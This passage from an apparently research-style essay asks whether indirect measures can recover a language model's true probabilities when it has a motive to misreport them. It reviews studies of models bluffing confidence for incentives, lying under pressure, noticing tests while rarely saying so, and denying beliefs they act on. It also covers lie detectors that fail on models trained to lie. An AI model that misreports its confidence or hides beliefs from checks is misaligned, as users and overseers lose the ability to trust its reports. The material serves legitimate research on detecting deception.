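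The researchers put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that any false report was due to incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. They tried 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience. The model claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. In 75 of the combinations, it claimed high confidence on at least half of the hard tasks.

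Where the theory predicts constant bluffing, the model bluffed 72% of the time. Its estimates of the user's behavior explain much of the difference. On average, it gave a 68% chance that the user would hire it after a high report, although this was certain. Its reports fitted its own estimates, since 95% of the time it chose the option to which it had assigned the higher payoff.

The researchers then used real multiple-choice mathematics questions and let the model report any level of confidence. This time it had to judge its own chance of being right. They compared its reports in the game with those it gave when they asked directly for its confidence.

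| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence in right answers minus that in wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The game doubled the model's overconfidence and halved the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. A user could correct a uniform exaggeration by subtracting it, but subtraction would not restore the lost difference between right and wrong answers.

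Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much the bluffing reduced the user's gains in the original two-round game. A user who believed every report would lose 68% of what they could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Information that the reports no longer contained accounted for 71% of this loss, so even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would lose about 48% of the potential gains.

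In the game, the model had a motive to bluff and was asked what payoff it expected from each report, so the 56% is not an estimate of how often models bluff in ordinary use. The experiment shows that a model can have a good estimate of its chances and still report something else. Better calibration training would not help in that situation, but a second source of information about the model's estimate might. On the mathematics questions, asking the model outside the game provided that information, but only because the motive to bluff was part of the game.

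### The argument in four premises

The case that implicit probabilities are harder to game rests on four premises:

1. Pressure to distort falls mainly on the stated number.
2. The model does not recognize an indirect question as a measurement of its probability.
3. A model that does recognize it will struggle to keep many answers in line with a false probability across fresh contexts.
4. Observers can detect the answers that don't fit.

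If the distortion comes from training and the model is not trying to mislead anyone, the claim about pressure alone is enough. If the model is deliberately misreporting, the argument can succeed either because the model doesn't recognize what the question measures or because it does but makes mistakes that observers notice. The second case requires both of the last two premises.

### Whether pressure falls mainly on the stated number

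Research on social bias is a useful comparison because developers have trained models not to express prejudice. In explicit tests, researchers ask a model openly about a stereotype. In implicit tests, they infer the stereotype from another task, such as associating words with groups of people. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found implicit bias in a model that showed none on existing tests. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) measured bias in two small Llama models during the post-training meant to make them behave acceptably. In the larger one, explicit bias fell almost to zero while implicit bias stayed about the same. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites a similar pattern across model sizes, with less explicit and more implicit bias in larger models.

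*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), however, found that this kind of training made implicit bias worse. When the context was ambiguous, the early layers of the trained models represented race less than those of models without this training, which probably kept the trained models' safeguards from activating. Training can therefore change an indirect measure as a side effect even when it doesn't have the intended effect on that measure. These studies are about associations and stereotypes, so they are only an analogy for the probabilities a model assigns to events.

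The *list experiment*, a method from opinion research, comes closer to a probability. People see several statements and say only how many they agree with. Half see an extra, sensitive statement. If the average count is 2.0 without that statement and 2.4 with it, about 40% of people agree with it, although nobody has said so individually. Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, ran list experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5, 100 times per condition. The sensitive statements were that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination and a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified".

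When Chupilkin asked about the statements directly, Claude rejected all four, and Gemini and GPT-5 accepted only the one about surveillance. In the list experiment, the counts implied that Claude and Gemini agreed to some extent with all four, while GPT-5 again accepted only the surveillance statement. Adding the false statement that the sun rises in the west did not change the counts, so the models were not just giving higher numbers for longer lists.

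But that statement is obviously false, so the check does not show how a model counts a statement it is undecided about. Requiring a yes or no also caused part of the difference. When Chupilkin asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, the models expressed some agreement with more of the statements. The list method may therefore reveal less concealment than the yes-or-no comparison suggests.

Pressure in a prompt also tends to change one answer but not others. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 scenarios that give a model a reason to make a false statement about a fact. The researchers also asked about the same fact three times without pressure and, for yes-or-no facts, added two indirect questions. If the answers without pressure agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief and counted a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie.

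Lie rates among the early-2025 models they tested ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation knew more of the facts but tended to lie more often. In a later test, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the share of honest answers by Llama 3.3 70B from 54% to 81% by changing its activations.

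MASK shows that a model's answers in a neutral context can differ from its statements under pressure. It doesn't show that indirect questions are harder to game, because most of its neutral questions were direct questions about the fact. The method also depends on removing the pressure. If training has given a model a lasting motive to hide something, the model will still have that motive when it answers the neutral questions.

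Some effects of training also show up in indirect measures. For example, post-training makes repeated answers more alike, so it affects sampling frequencies at least as much as stated confidence. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, found another effect in a game with two urns of colored chips. A model had to judge which urn a chip came from, using its own chip and another participant's report of a second one. Before combining the evidence, the model stated how reliable it thought the other participant was.

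Models from OpenAI and Anthropic often gave a reliability of 50%, which makes a report worthless, and wrote that they were not using the participant's race. In the configuration with the widest gap, this happened in 46% of sessions when the participant was Black and 9% when the participant was white. This can have a large effect on the final probability. Suppose two urns are equally likely, and 70% of the chips in the first are red and 30% in the second. A report of a red chip from someone who is right 80% of the time should raise the probability of the first urn to 62%. If the model treats the report as worthless, the probability stays at 50%.

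The distortion came from a rule about fairness, although the question was about chips. The measure was only partly indirect because the model stated the reliability as a number. Still, the result shows that training aimed at one kind of statement can affect a probability on an unrelated subject.

### Whether the model recognizes the measurement

A model asked to price flood insurance has no obvious reason to think someone wants its probability of a flood. The models with implanted false beliefs likewise revealed them in recipes and budgets that never mentioned the belief. But current models often suspect they are being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a model's silence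 about a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

Awareness of being tested can also affect what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which used tools to read the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema notes that Anthropic did not report how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

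This evidence weakens the premise less than it may seem to, because most of it comes from safety tests, whose scenarios can themselves look suspicious. A model that suspects a test still has to work out what the test measures and which answer would serve its aims. If it thinks the insurance question is a test of arithmetic, it has no reason to change the premium. In the audit study, models followed incentives closely when they could read the payoffs from a table, but much less closely when they had to work them out. More capable models will presumably be better at inferring payoffs.

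Whether a model can recognize an indirect question as a test also matters less if it distorts its answers by default. A model trained to treat floods as unlikely would set a low flood insurance premium whether or not it recognized the test.

### Whether a false probability is hard to maintain

Suppose a model gives a rate cut by June a 35% chance but wants to appear to believe in 10%. The false number has consequences for many other answers:

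| Question | Answer at 35% | Answer at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of the rate, now 4% | 3.91% | 3.98% |
| Bet on a cut that pays 3:1 | Accept | Refuse |
| Stories in which the bank has cut, out of 100 | About 35 | About 10 |
| Chance of a cut with and without a recession, which has a 20% chance | 75% and 25% | For example, 30% and 5% |

The table assumes at most one quarter-point cut, a model that maximizes expected money, and no distortion from storytelling conventions. In a fresh context, the model cannot look up its earlier answers to keep them consistent. Models often give incoherent probabilities across separate chats even when they have no reason to mislead, and when ArbitrageForecaster repaired one kind of inconsistency, others remained. This may be a reason to doubt that a model could keep up a false probability.

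Models also have trouble keeping information out of longer texts. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing or hinting at it. Another copy of the model then had to pick which of two stories went with a given word. Llama 4 was right 79% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 78%, compared with 50% by chance, even though the word never appeared in the story. One model whose secret word was "violin" described an elegant stringed instrument.

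When the researchers told the models to avoid every theme connected with the word, most overcorrected. The guesser chose correctly only 25% of the time for Opus 4.6 and 9% for GPT-5.4. Someone who knew about the avoidance could have reversed the guesses and been right 75% and 91% of the time. But telling the guesser to look for conspicuous gaps raised its accuracy above chance for only two of six models.

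Inferring probabilities from stories is difficult when the model may be avoiding a subject. If a central bank never cuts rates in 100 stories, the model may assign a cut a low probability, or it may assign it a high one and be avoiding the subject. The researcher would have to know which before making any correction.

The leakage disappeared when models wrote short jokes, partly because they told the same stock jokes whatever the word was. Small models did not leak the word in stories either, but models with 12 billion parameters or more did. The secret in these tests was a word in the prompt, so the results may not apply to a probability that the model learned in training.

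A more serious objection is that a model doesn't need to remember a lie to repeat it. Every conversation uses the same parameters, so a model trained to act as if a rate cut had a 10% chance would do so each time. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 versions of two Qwen models that consistently denied something in new conversations while continuing to act on it. For example, some acted on the belief that the user was a woman but denied having any information about the user's gender.

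These models still revealed their beliefs in other tasks. When one translated a sentence about a trip to a bakery into French, it used feminine endings for the speaker. On tasks unlike those in training, models with a belief about gender acted on it an average of 60% of the time in the older Qwen version and 78% in the newer one. But the models had been trained to use the belief in tasks and deny it only when asked about it, so these results don't show what would have happened if they had also learned to hide it in translations.

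Staying consistent may also be easier for stronger models, which would make incoherence a weaker protection against them. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number predicted most of the strongest models' answers across bets, screening decisions and reports. A model that can apply its real probability this consistently could probably do the same with a false one, particularly if it can reason before each answer and work out what the false number implies.

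### Whether observers can detect the slips

A model may give inconsistent answers without trying to hide anything. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles and then gave them specific choices. For example, a model might agree that it should avoid gender stereotypes and then have to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and an engineer. Nothing in the experiment gave the models a reason to hide their principles, yet the share of choices that followed a principle differed from the share of general answers supporting it by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Small changes to the scenario often reversed a choice.

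A researcher therefore needs to know how often a model's answers conflict when it has no motive to mislead. Suppose 20% of its indirect answers conflict with its stated probability on neutral subjects, and 30% do on a subject where it might gain by misleading. With 64 answers on the sensitive subject, this difference is two standard errors, assuming the 20% is known precisely. The direction of the conflicts also helps, because random errors should fall on both sides of the stated probability, whereas the indirect answers of a model that hides a higher probability should mostly imply one above it. A false alarm is still possible, since the model's answers could conflict more often just because the sensitive subject is harder.

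Cooney and colleagues tested several lie detectors on models that lied because of an instruction in the prompt, and on the models they had trained to deny a belief. For one detector, they asked the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the possible lie and looked for a pattern in the token probabilities of its answers. The other two detectors in the table are probes. Each score is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so 0.50 is chance.

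| Detector | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the model's original answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The detector that asked unrelated, indirect questions failed completely on the trained models. Part of the drop came from the kind of lie, since this detector and the first probe also did badly when a prompt told a model to deny knowing the user's gender. A separate language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favored it because the researchers had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

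None of these detectors estimates a probability, so bets or linked forecasts could still do better. But the results show that an indirect test can work well when a model is told to lie and fail when it has been trained to lie.

It can also be unclear whether a model is lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a persona might make a model lie, change what it believes, or make it play a part without intending to deceive. If a model playing a cheerful salesperson gives a product a 95% chance of working and a neutral version gives it 70%, the 25-point gap alone does not show which of these happened.

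### The perfectly consistent liar

Suppose a model has a 35% estimate of a rate cut somewhere in its activations, but gives every answer as if the probability were 10%, including its forecasts, bets, stories and conditional probabilities. No test based only on its answers can distinguish it from a model that really believes 10%, however many kinds of question the test includes. Testing whether its actions contain information missing from its reports would not help either, because its actions contain none.

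If the model also behaves this way outside tests, it isn't gaming the measure in the sense used here. It acts on the 10% in everything it does, so that is the right number for predicting its behavior. An interpretationist would say that 10% is its belief, while a representationalist might disagree and look for the 35% in its activations. The disagreement would matter to someone who wanted the best forecast rather than a prediction of the model's behavior.

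A model that is gaming the questions must still act on its 35% belief somewhere, though it might do so only when it thinks nobody is checking or when the stakes are real. When its actions have real consequences, pretending means giving up a gain. If a ticket that pays $100 after a rate cut costs $20, a model that believes a cut has a 35% chance expects to gain $15 by buying it, and has to give up that profit to keep pretending. If the bet is imaginary, or if the model can recognize which bets are tests, it loses nothing by pretending.

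The strongest indirect evidence would therefore come from decisions that a model makes in its normal work, provided it cannot predict which ones an observer will examine. Random checks serve the same purpose as in the audit study, where a 10% chance of an audit for every item was nearly enough to make honesty the best strategy. Such decisions are harder to interpret than laboratory bets, though, because the observer knows less about the payoffs.

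### When developers train on an indirect measure

An indirect measure loses part of its advantage once developers use it in training, because training can then distort that measure too. If a developer rewards a model whenever its stated confidence matches its sampling frequency, the model can earn the reward by stating a more accurate number or by changing how often it gives each answer. A reward for coherent probabilities has a similar weakness, since a model can satisfy many of the rules of probability by answering 50% to everything.

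Training on indirect measures can still be useful. If the reward also depends on real outcomes, the model has to be accurate to earn it, as long as the reward doesn't determine which outcomes anyone sees. But the developer can no longer use the same measure as an independent check. The developer could keep some kinds of question out of training and use them only for testing. Even these may not stay independent, because training on bets could also change a model's answers about insurance.

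Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to evade the detectors, though they consider doing so an important next step. Their results may therefore overstate how well the detectors would work against a model trained to evade them.

### The missing experiment

No study found so far gives a model a known probability and a motive to hide it, then compares all the ways of recovering it. Cooney and colleagues came closest, but their models hid facts and habits rather than probabilities. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also trained models to keep secrets and compared several methods of extracting them. Some methods used only text, and others used the models' activations.

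Researchers could test this directly by training a model on evidence that makes an invented event 35% likely, then rewarding it for convincing an observer that the chance is 10%. They would estimate the model's probability from its stated confidence, repeated answers, linked forecasts, stories, bets and activations. They would need the same estimates from a model with no motive to mislead, to measure each method's ordinary error, and from a model trained on evidence for 10%, to check that a method can distinguish a hidden 35% from an honest 10%.

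Such an experiment would still face a problem that Cooney and colleagues describe as circular. To know that the deceptive model really holds a probability of 35%, the researchers must find some answer or internal state that reveals it. They could therefore study only models whose deception is detectable in at least one setting.
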